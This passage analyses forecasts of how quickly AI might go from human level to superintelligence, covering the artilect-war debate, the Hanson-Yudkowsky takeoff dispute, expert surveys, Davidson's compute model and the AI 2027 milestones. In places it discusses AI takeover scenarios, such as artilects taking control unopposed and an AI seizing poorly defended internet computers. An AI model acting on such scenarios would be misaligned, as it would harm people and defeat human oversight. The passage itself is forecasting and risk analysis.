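The case with a head start is probably the most realistic of the five. In 1989 De Garis was asking for a world conference, and in 2008 he thought the debate had already begun in China and the English-speaking countries. In 2020 Goertzel forecast human-level AI in five to twenty years and superhuman AI less than three years after that. Opponents who began organising in 2020 and needed six years would have been ready by 2026, before or during the period when he expected the first human-level system. The timing reply works against them only if they wait for that system to start organising.

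In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend raising awareness now so that, when decisions have to be made, people can understand the situation sooner and decide better. The same preparation would also shorten the time it takes to form an opposition, which could lead to a treaty or to sabotage.

De Garis later suggested that the struggle might be over before the first artilect was built. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) reports an essay in which he argued that Terran politicians would outlaw artilects before anyone could build them. He used this to dismiss research on making artilects friendly, since no politician would trust it. 33rd Square called this by far his weakest argument and replied that someone, somewhere, would break the ban, as someone would with human cloning. The reply is fair, but a ban that some people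 break gives governments a reason to use force against them. In 2008 de Garis had thought the industry's economic and military momentum would be very hard to stop. If both views are right, violence could start with the enforcement of a law, years before any artilect existed.

### Armies that already exist

The four years for organising apply to a movement that starts without soldiers. States already have soldiers, weapons and war planners. Zweibelson's article, published by the United States Marine Corps' university press, predicts that AI beyond human ability will immediately and totally disrupt strategic thought, so at least some military scholars are already working on the problem. A government that learned of a rival's project might need months rather than years to respond, and might spend most of that time deciding what to do.

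De Garis himself expected the United States and China to compete so closely that neither could risk falling behind in robot soldiers, and he expected Cosmism to become entrenched in both defence ministries. His Terrans would therefore face armies on the Cosmist side, which explains why they have to take over a government first. But two governments that both want artilects could also fight each other, even without a Terran party, because each might fear that the other would build artilects first and settle the rivalry permanently.

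A war of this kind could fit into two or three years. Unlike the sides in the artilect war, the states would be fighting over who builds the machines, and none of them would necessarily be trying to prevent the machines from being built. A state might prefer a bargain to a preventive attack, but lack of time to raise an army would not stop it from attacking. The five-year limit is therefore a much better argument against a war between new ideological movements than against war in general.

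### What replaces the war

If Terrans have no time to organise, they also have no time to stop the artilects. De Garis expected artilects to become intelligent and powerful enough to defeat humans easily. If the interval were short, they could take control without a war because nobody would be in a position to resist. The Terrans would face the outcome they most feared, but without a dominance contest in the ordinary sense.

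An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between war and extermination. In a world of ten billion people, a short interval brings no war among humans but a 10% chance that artilects exterminate everyone, or one billion deaths on average. A long interval gives opponents time to halve that risk to 5%, or half a billion deaths on average, but they may also fight a war that kills three billion. The long interval is then safer if the chance of war is below about 17%. If the extra time did nothing to reduce the risk from artilects, any chance of war would make the long interval worse.

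Ray Kurzweil expects neither outcome, because he thinks people will merge with their technology. If most people added to their own minds a little at a time, there might be few Terrans left to start a war. But merging would also take time, because people would have to adopt the additions, get used to them and keep pace with machines that were improving on their own. If the interval were too short to raise an army, it would probably be too short for this too.

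## Expert surveys and the dispute over fast and slow takeoff, 2008 to 2018

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky resumed their 1996 argument in a long series of blog posts, which they later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for very fast self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought a single AI that could redesign itself might become overwhelmingly capable within days or weeks, before anyone could catch up. Hanson expected many firms to trade and copy improvements over years, so that none of them would get far ahead.

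Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools often improve one another in bursts, but that the bursts usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

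The closest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was the laboratory of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed any important idea, but useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which take a large community of makers and users to supply.

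Yudkowsky attributed the difference mostly to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. A mouse helps a programmer write the next program slightly faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain. An AI that improves its own design also improves the system that will do the next redesign. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

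Hanson listed conditions that put the best competitor far ahead of the others, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors close together, such as shared standards and leaks of information. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, suggesting for example that an AI could seize all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. They disagreed about which conditions would apply to AI. Hanson pointed out that the earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, while the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time.

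Neither precedent helps much in estimating the interval. Engelbart's team was made up of people using better tools, so its failure is weak evidence about machines that do the research themselves, although those machines might also need thousands of small insights from users. Human brains grew over millions of years, which is fast for evolution but gives no reason to expect a takeoff within a week.

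### The AGI-09 survey

In March 2009 Ben Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers working towards general AI. They asked when AI would do a third-grader's schoolwork, pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, do Nobel-quality science, and become superhuman. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) gives the highlights, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) gives the full results.

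*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the participants' median dates as 2030 for third grade, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a median of 2045 for superhuman AI. These dates imply that superhuman AI would arrive fifteen years after the third-grade milestone, five years after the Turing test, and in the same year as Nobel-quality work. The participants disagreed about which of these milestones would come first. One thought the Turing test was harder than Nobel-quality science because a machine would have to hide the ways in which it was superior.

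Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters expect human-level AI in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and superhuman AI in 2070, 2041 and 2051 respectively. The medians are 2040 and 2051, which are eleven years apart, but the first forecaster expects an interval of forty years and the other two expect one year.

The median for superhuman AI was also fragile. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post about the survey, Elhefnawy (2010) counted eleven participants who expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine who answered "never". The median of 21 answers is the eleventh in order, so if one of those eleven participants had answered "never" instead, the median would not have fallen in the 2040s.

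The participants' reasoning may be more useful than their dates. When Goertzel and colleagues asked them to imagine $100 billion a year in extra funding, most expected little benefit, and several thought it would slow the field down. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. That view is very different from Solomonoff's equations, in which spending sets the pace. It is closer to Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, because a single group can suddenly get ahead in a field that depends on a few breakthroughs. But the participants belonged to small research groups themselves, so they had reason to think small groups important. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) adds that people at such a conference are probably much more optimistic about dates than AI researchers in general.

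### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about the interval directly. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on general AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) responded.

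In their survey of AI experts, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median dates by which respondents thought it 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that, once such a machine existed, machine intelligence that greatly surpassed every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

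Neither figure says how likely an interval of under five or ten years is. Someone who wants a number has to draw a line between the two answers and read it off. A straight line gives, for five years,

10 + 65 × (5 − 2)/(30 − 2) = 17%

and 29% for ten years. But people may think about durations in proportions, so that the step from two years to four seems as large as the step from fifteen to thirty. A line on a logarithmic time scale gives

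10 + 65 × ln(5/2)/ln(30/2) = 32%

for five years and 49% for ten. The middle columns of this table show the results of both methods for each group, with the straight line first.

| Group | Answers | Within 2 years | Within 5 years, interpolated | Within 10 years, interpolated | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 15–27% | 24–40% | 60% |
| General AI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 23–40% | 36–60% | 90% |
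| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 10–22% | 19–35% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 10–20% | 18–32% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 17–32% | 29–49% | 75% |

The figures for five and ten years are interpolated from the two medians, since nobody in the survey gave an opinion about either period. The medians establish only that each figure lies between 10% and 75%.

If the interpolation is roughly right, the respondents as a whole thought the interval was at least as likely to be longer than ten years as shorter, and that under five years was possible but unlikely. According to the argument from timing, the interval they predicted would be long enough for a dominance contest. The most-cited authors would put the chance of more than ten years at 68% to 82%, which includes the chance that superintelligence never comes.

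The answers also roughly fit a constant yearly chance of superintelligence arriving, given that it had not arrived already. On that assumption, a 10% chance over two years would grow to 79% over thirty, close to the 75% that respondents gave. The fit is closer still for three of the groups. The general AI group's 15% would grow to 91%, against the 90% it gave, and the 5% given by the Greek association and the most-cited authors would grow to 54%, against 55% and 50%. The philosophy group fits badly, since its 10% would also grow to 79% but its members gave only 60%. The overall pattern may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from people who thought superintelligence depended on a discovery that might come at any time. People who had a feedback loop in mind, with each improvement bringing the next one closer, would be more likely to expect an interval of some typical length.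 With a constant yearly chance, the overall figures would be 23% for five years and 41% for ten, between the results of the two lines.

The overall medians depend heavily on who replied. The general AI group supplied 42% of the answers and was the most confident of a quick transition. Its median of 90% for a transition within thirty years helps explain why the overall median is well above every other group's. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that this group was also the keenest to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused and told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They tried to measure the selection bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied. The three who then replied gave answers that did not suggest the others expected later dates, but three is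 far too few to settle the matter.

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. None of those who replied expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. The poll didn't measure the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, although people often contrast it with Müller and Bostrom's. A Fellow who expected human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later would have chosen "more than 25 years".

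### How a lead becomes a decisive advantage

Bostrom expected a shorter interval than most of the people he surveyed. In his 2014 book he argued that the speed of takeoff largely determines whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has begun. If it lasts many years, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

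His argument compares the leader's head start with the time AI takes to improve. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another on the same path, and capability keeps doubling at a fixed rate. If it doubles every year, the leader's systems are 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. They are 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months, 64 times if it doubles every month, and 67 million times if it doubles every week. A lead that hardly matters in ordinary competition could therefore become overwhelming without getting any longer.

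A follower does better if it can copy the leader. If capability doubled weekly, a follower that obtained the leader's methods after one month instead of six would still face systems about 20 times as capable as its own. With monthly doublings, the gap would be only a factor of two. These figures illustrate Hanson's point about leaky information. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which tries to map the whole disagreement, adds that high fixed costs would leave fewer projects in the race, and that even an intelligence explosion need not produce a single winner if everyone speeds up together.

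Some early readers of Bostrom's book thought his case for a fast takeoff was weak. He had suggested that a new human-level AI might improve very quickly by reading the internet or moving to more hardware. In the comments under *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, one reader asked why the system would not have already read most of the internet on its way to human level. Cheap extra hardware would probably also be in use by then. Companies later trained language models on much of the public web while the models were still far below human level in most respects, which supports the objection. A harder problem for Bostrom, raised in the same discussion, was that a single project could take over the world only if it contributed about as much to its own progress as everyone else could. He gave no figures to suggest that it would.

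Goertzel (2015), in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that shares the book's title, agreed with Bostrom that the interval between human-level AI and the singularity would be well short of the 16 years in Ray Kurzweil's forecast, which put the first in 2029 and the second in 2045. But he objected to Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which "Nobody even notices anything unusual before the game is already lost." Goertzel asked why anyone should think of making new minds as a contest between us and them. A fast takeoff, he argued, might also lead to a wonderful future, or to machines that went elsewhere and ignored people. He granted that most possible minds might well be indifferent to humans, but argued that the ones people actually build and teach would not be a random sample.

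Goertzel is right that an overwhelming advantage does not imply a wish to use it against people. But Bostrom's concept describes what the leader could do, and other people would have to react before they knew what the leader wanted. At AGI-09, only four of the 21 participants gave the same chance of a bad outcome whether an open-source project, the United States military or a private company built the first machine to pass the Turing test. The rest thought it mattered who built it first, which is a reason to worry about somebody else's lead even if one trusts the machines.

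The two also disagreed about who should build the machines. Bostrom suggested that an international project might have to isolate its scientists and restrict their communication with the outside world. Goertzel was developing his own system as open-source software and guessed that many AIs, built in different places and forced to coordinate, would be safer than one. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called Bostrom's plan "the highway to tyranny" because whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few. So a plan meant to prevent a race could start a struggle over who ran the project. But Goertzel's alternative depends on a takeoff slow enough that shared code stays nearly current. If capability doubled every week, a group that published its code monthly would have about 20 times its readers' capability by the time of each release.

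### Christiano's slow takeoff

By 2018 Paul Christiano had become the best-known defender of gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in the debate, but notes that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one year, which was his definition of a slow takeoff. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

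None of this sets the length of the interval, but suppose, as an illustration, that each doubling of world output takes half as long as the one before, so that successive doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. All four doublings together take 15 years, and the last three take 7. A slow takeoff in this sense could easily fall between the five-year and ten-year limits. The warning would be hard to miss, because the economy would be growing far faster than people were used to.

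This schedule has the same form as the sum Yudkowsky posted in 1996, and it would reach infinity one year after the one-year doubling ended. So the two men could agree that growth would become explosive, but they disagreed about whether AI would transform the economy before then.

Hanson's view fits Christiano's definition badly. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarizes his view that the economy would settle into doubling every few weeks or months, without a sudden jump or an intelligence explosion. If a small AI sector grew that quickly, total output could double within a year before any four-year doubling had occurred. Christiano's test would classify this as a fast takeoff, even though Hanson took the gradualist side in 2008 and expected many firms to share in the growth.

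Christiano mainly argued that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse general AI would have almost as large an effect on the world as a better one. He therefore expected someone to build the worse AI first and change the world with it. He thought the historical record supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. By the same reasoning, an AI that improves itself more slowly should come before one that does so very quickly.

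The best counterargument to slow takeoff that Christiano knew of was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Only humans took over the planet, even though the two species have similar brains. If an AI slightly below human level were as useless for science as a chimpanzee, it would change little, and the next step up would come as a shock. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for doing science, while companies would be trying hard to make every system useful. Good had made the same argument in 1959, without the comparison to chimpanzees, when he proposed that mechanical brains have a critical size.

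The dispute depends largely on how many discoveries still separate existing systems from human-level ones. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats these discoveries as roughly equal steps, so the last of a hundred would add little, while the last of two could take AI from well below human level to human level or beyond. Some technologies also work badly until every part is in place. Completing 99% of the work of copying a human brain into a computer, for example, would probably not produce anything close to 99% of a mind. The AI researcher Stuart Russell named four areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs, including language and common sense, but such a short list can support either a fast or a slow takeoff, because each area might turn out to need a long series of smaller advances.

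### How much the experts' opinions are worth

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed a way to judge forecasts like these. They began with psychological research which found that experts' reliability depends more on the task than on the person. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, when they can break the problem into parts, and when they agree on what they are looking at. They do badly at unique tasks without feedback.

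Forecasts of the date of human-level AI fail nearly all of these tests, and their record is poor, as expected. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 such forecasts made between 1950 and 2012. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' forecasts and 27 years for non-experts'. More than a third of all the forecasts predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and the forecasts that had already failed followed the same pattern.

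Armstrong and colleagues did not test forecasts of the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, but these are probably no better than the forecasts they did test. No machine has yet made that transition, so respondents in 2012 could not have learned from past errors about it. Trusting the most-cited authors, with their 5% and 50%, over conference-goers committed to building general AI doesn't help either, because Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence that people are good at choosing between competing experts. Two of their cases show how credentials can mislead. The founders of the field, who planned the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, had the best credentials of anyone but badly misjudged how hard their problems were. Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, was right about many of those difficulties in 1965.

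Later surveys give more reason for doubt. Everitt and colleagues report that in a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, those from Asia expected AI to outperform human workers more than 30 years sooner than those from North America. Both groups had access to the same published research, so knowledge of the technology is unlikely to explain most of the difference. In data collected by AI Impacts, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That 13-year shift is larger than the difference between a five-year and a ten-year interval.

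Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes predictably from more work and money, like the steady improvement of computer chips. Insight requires a new idea, and its date is much harder to forecast. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote. They could not have predicted the date of a proof by counting the mathematicians working on it. The interval can in principle be calculated if the step to superintelligence mostly takes grind, but if it takes insight, the best possible forecast may be something like the constant yearly chance in Müller and Bostrom's results.

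Models can fail too. One of Hanson's models treats the growth of brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series and uses it to predict when the next transformation will come and how fast it will be. Armstrong and colleagues tested it by imagining a slightly different history. If Europe had lacked large coal deposits, industry might have come much later, and the model would then predict a different date and speed for AI, although nothing about AI itself would have changed. They thought Moore's law stood up better to this test, since it is hard to think of a small change in history that would have broken it.

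The surveys are good evidence that informed people took both short and long intervals seriously in 2012, but they don't support any particular probability well. An argument that depends on the chance of an interval under five years being 17% rather than 32% should not rest on them. Armstrong and colleagues recommended breaking a question into parts and building a simple model, even when experts have to guess at the parts. For the interval, that means estimating how much research AI systems could do at each level of ability, how much harder each improvement is than the last, and how long each round of improvement takes.

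## Estimates from computing power and research milestones, 2023 to 2025

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimated the interval from a distance and a speed. The distance is the extra computing power needed to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The speed is how quickly that power grows. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they prioritised it. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, because roughly half of world output pays for labour and AI could do a fifth of that labour.

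Davidson measured computing power as effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so if a training run with 2025 algorithms needs a tenth of the operations it would have needed with 2020 algorithms, each operation in 2025 counts as ten. Davidson assumed that enough effective compute would produce human-level AI without a fundamentally new method. He guessed that training such an AI would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, hundreds of billions of times as many as the largest training run had used at the time of his estimate.

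### How far apart 20% and 100% are

Davidson's best guess was that automating everything would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth, or four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. He based this partly on OpenAI's language models. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from automating a fifth to automating everything. Together they would take 90,000 times as much compute, or nearly five orders of magnitude.

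Human brains suggest a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average, so a brain ten times larger would add 120 points if the pattern held that far, which Davidson called a heroic extrapolation. Training a model ten times larger might take 100 times as much compute. But this treats intelligence as a single scale. AI has a good memory and never gets tired, so it might automate a fifth of all tasks while remaining very bad at others. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of his work, Davidson observes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that don't bring us close to automating the rest.

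### How fast AI would cross the gap

Davidson expected investment to jump once AI could automate about 6% of tasks and companies grasped what it was worth. From then on, he had world spending on AI chips growing by 22% a year, the computing power that a dollar buys by about 23%, and software quality by 31%. These are continuous growth rates, so they add up to 76% a year, or a third of an order of magnitude. Chip progress speeds up as research accumulates, and Davidson put the combined rate at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Companies could also give the largest training run a growing share of the world's chips, which would cover one order of magnitude before the share reached its limit. Averaged over the whole gap, the speed is about 0.5:

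4 orders of magnitude / 0.5 a year = 8 years

This is how long the crossing would take if nobody used the new systems for research. If AI does a share *x* of the research tasks and people move to the others, research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), which is 1.25 at 20% and 2 at 50%. The speedup could be larger, because many more AI systems than people could work on the automated tasks. Under Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks would slow research, the upper limit is the cube of these factors, or about 2 at 20% and 8 at 50%.

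The table below uses the lower figures and supposes that AI's share of tasks rises by 20 percentage points with each order of magnitude.

| AI's share of tasks | Years without AI help | Average share left to people | Years with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 40% to 60% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | 8 | | 3.2 |

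With AI help, crossing the gap is 2.5 times as fast, and the last order of magnitude takes ten weeks. Somebody who noticed the change halfway across would have less than ten months left. The example is too simple, because it speeds up spending along with research and ignores that new ideas get harder to find. Davidson's full simulation included more obstacles, which lengthened the crossing from eight years to twelve without AI help. AI help cut that to about five.

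He also ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs, and the median fell to just under three years. One reason is that he threw out combinations of inputs which implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, and those combinations tended to have large gaps. Another is that in many of the runs, AI research was easier to automate than other work.

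### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson adjusted the results by hand. He made takeoffs of under a year about ten percentage points likelier, because a sudden jump in ability might carry AI across even a large gap, and made the others about 30% longer to allow for delays that the model left out. His summary gives these probabilities, all on the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All tasks, if human-level AI needs only 10³¹ operations |
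|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Davidson gave about a 60% chance to a takeoff of under five years, so by the five-year rule the interval would probably be too short for a dominance contest. On his figures, it has only a 20% chance of lasting ten years, which the rule counts as long enough. He also starts measuring early, when AI is still much worse than people at most things.

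Davidson separately estimated that going from full automation to superintelligence would take less than a year. The blog Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation behind this estimate. Suppose 20,000 good researchers currently take two years to double the quality of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. By the time human-level AI exists, the easy ideas have been used up and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. But a company that can afford to train such an AI can also afford to run about 100 million copies of it, and 100 million workers do 4 million years of work in about two weeks. The original calculation rounds this up to a month.

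The weak point is the assumption that 100 million copies work 100 million times as fast as one, since they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Davidson acknowledged that retraining large models could take months and that software progress might have become much harder by then, but he still expected less than a year.

These figures all describe what AI could do, and its visible effects might come much later. Davidson thought that AI that did what people wanted would take around ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because of ordinary delays, opposition from workers and caution about handing over decisions. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when somebody built a system capable of disempowering humanity. In the median results of his simulations, the doubling time of world output fell from 8.4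 years, five years before full automation, to 2.4 years, two years before it. He thought even this was too fast, because the model assumed that companies deploy AI as soon as it works. People who relied on economic statistics for a warning could therefore get it very late.

### How much the 2023 figures depend on guesses

Davidson's model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty lesser ones. Astral Codex Ten called every number "at best an educated guess and at worst a wild guess", and tried changing them. The date of human-level AI changed easily, but some kind of explosion was hard to avoid. Changing a single input prevented it only if extra researchers contributed almost nothing, or if the tasks AI cannot do held up everything else almost completely. Neither assumption fits ordinary economic data well, although no economy has had 100 million disembodied AI workers. Choosing cautious values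 for all the inputs at once also prevented the explosion, so the result is less robust than testing them one at a time suggests.

Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that the inputs for how quickly and how completely AI takes over research dominate the model's output, and that nobody has systematically replicated the model or looked for where it fails.

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Trent Kannegieter argues that Davidson overestimated how much progress large research efforts make. Davidson raised research effort to the power 0.7, so ten times the effort gives five times the progress. Kannegieter thought rival AI companies would waste much more effort because they work in secret and duplicate one another's projects. Lowering the exponent to 0.1 moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter replied that many industries have secretive rivals, and that an assistant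 who doubles a researcher's speed is not the same as a second researcher. The reply is persuasive, and 0.1 is extreme, since doubling the effort would then speed up progress by only 7%. But Davidson's own tests ranked this exponent among the three inputs that most affect the length of takeoff, so a less extreme change could still add years to it.

Kannegieter also pointed out that the equation for effective compute has no term for data. Davidson had listed this as a limitation, and said data could lengthen or shorten takeoff, depending on how quickly companies can produce what they need.

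The shape of the automation curve is also a guess. Davidson's formula calculates the compute needed to automate 5% or 10% of tasks from the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%. Suppose the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson estimated, but the estimate for 20% stays the same. The formula then cuts the compute needed for the first 5% to about a twelfth, so the investment boom begins earlier. There is no obvious reason why a higher requirement for the hardest tasks should lower the requirement for the easiest ones.

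Davidson's dates have held up poorly. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2023 that his guess of 2034 for the investment boom already looked much too late. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than he expected, and that his model, updated with newer data, put human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth also closes any given gap sooner, so his model implies that his 2023 figures for the interval are probably somewhat too long.

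### The milestones of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the estimates behind the scenario's last nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take to get from one kind of AI to the next on a fixed supply of chips, and then how much AI would speed up that work. They did not try to measure the distance between one kind and the next in computing power.

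Their starting point is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming for AI research as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher does all of the research at that speed, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher has a lead over the company's best human researcher that is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher. Superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every cognitive field.

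| Step | Human-only time | Research speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

More than a century of human research thus fits into about a year. The three medians add up to nine months, but each step has a small chance of taking very long, which raises the median for the total. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 80% odds that superintelligence would follow between June 2027 and sometime after 2100. The top of that range is so late partly because they assumed no growth in computing power.

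### The middle step, reproduced

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the 19 years by counting how much research people had done. They assumed that ten years' worth, at the 2025 pace, would be enough to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher. Five more years would take it to the level of a superhuman AI researcher, so the total stock of research would grow from 10 to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. The next step is by definition twice as large, and they took this to mean multiplying the stock by 1.5 twice:

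15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

The estimate is extremely sensitive to the assumption that the earlier jump takes five years. If that jump takes one year, this step takes 2.3 years. If it takes ten years, this step takes 60, and if it takes 25, this step takes nearly 400. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered anything from one year to 25 reasonably likely for the earlier jump.

To turn 19 years into calendar time, they let the speed-up rise exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work progresses. When a fraction *p* of the work is complete, research runs 25 × 10ᵖ times as fast as it would with people alone. Adding up the time over the whole step gives

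(19/25) × (1 − 1/10)/ln 10 = 0.30 years

or about three and a half months. If the speed-up stayed at 25 until the work was finished, the step would take nine months. If it rose in a straight line, the step would take a little over two. The choice of curve therefore changes the answer by a factor of four, but none of the three takes a year. The 19 years and the speed-ups matter much more.

The speed-ups come mainly from small surveys and guesswork. For the figure of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland began with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have no extra chips, and so have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thinking. An informal poll of six AI safety researchers suggested that people with a tenth of their usual computing power would work at 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies and estimated an overall speed-up of 7 times.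 They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies share blind spots, which gave 26. A second method, based on interviews with five current and former employees of leading AI companies, gave 24. A third method gave 417, which they rejected mostly because it felt too high.

The two answers are close together, but they are not independent, because both use the same factor of 2.5 from a survey of eight friends and acquaintances. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted, expected the first two steps to take about 0.55 years and one year, instead of 0.3 years each. Only three or four people answered, but their figures suggest how much the result depends on who makes the estimates.

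### Work that AI cannot speed up

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* gives the best-known objection to speed-ups of this size. Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, the part of a job that stays slow limits how fast the whole job can go. If 10% of research takes as long as ever, research as a whole can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the other 90% becomes. A speed-up of 2,000 times would need AI to accelerate all but 0.05% of the work. Building AI also involves cleaning data, managing training runs, designing tests and checking safety, and some of this will probably take longer to automate than coding.

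The table below shows how such limits would change the forecast. The human-only times stay at 4, 19 and 95 years, and the speed-up rises as before until it reaches the limit.

| Work that AI cannot speed up | Largest speed-up | Superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0.9 years |
| 1% | 100 | 1.7 years |
| 4% | 25 | 5.0 years |
| 10% | 10 | 11.9 years |

A few per cent of the work at an AI company can therefore determine whether the interval is long enough for a dominance contest.

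Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection and replied that AI could get around a slow task by doing less of it. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, an AI that chooses much better experiments can still more than double the rate of progress. The critic answered that research involves too many different tasks for skill at one to make up for weakness at all the others.

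In the comments, a supporter of the forecast pointed out that the milestones rule out most slow tasks. A superhuman AI researcher can by definition do everything that the best human researcher does, 30 times as fast, so no intellectual task can stay at human speed. The critic largely accepted this and said the criticism had rested on a misreading of the milestones. They still disagreed about how long it would take to build an AI that met such a demanding definition. Even if people alone would need 15 years for the first step instead of 4, that step would take only a year and a half at the assumed speed-ups.

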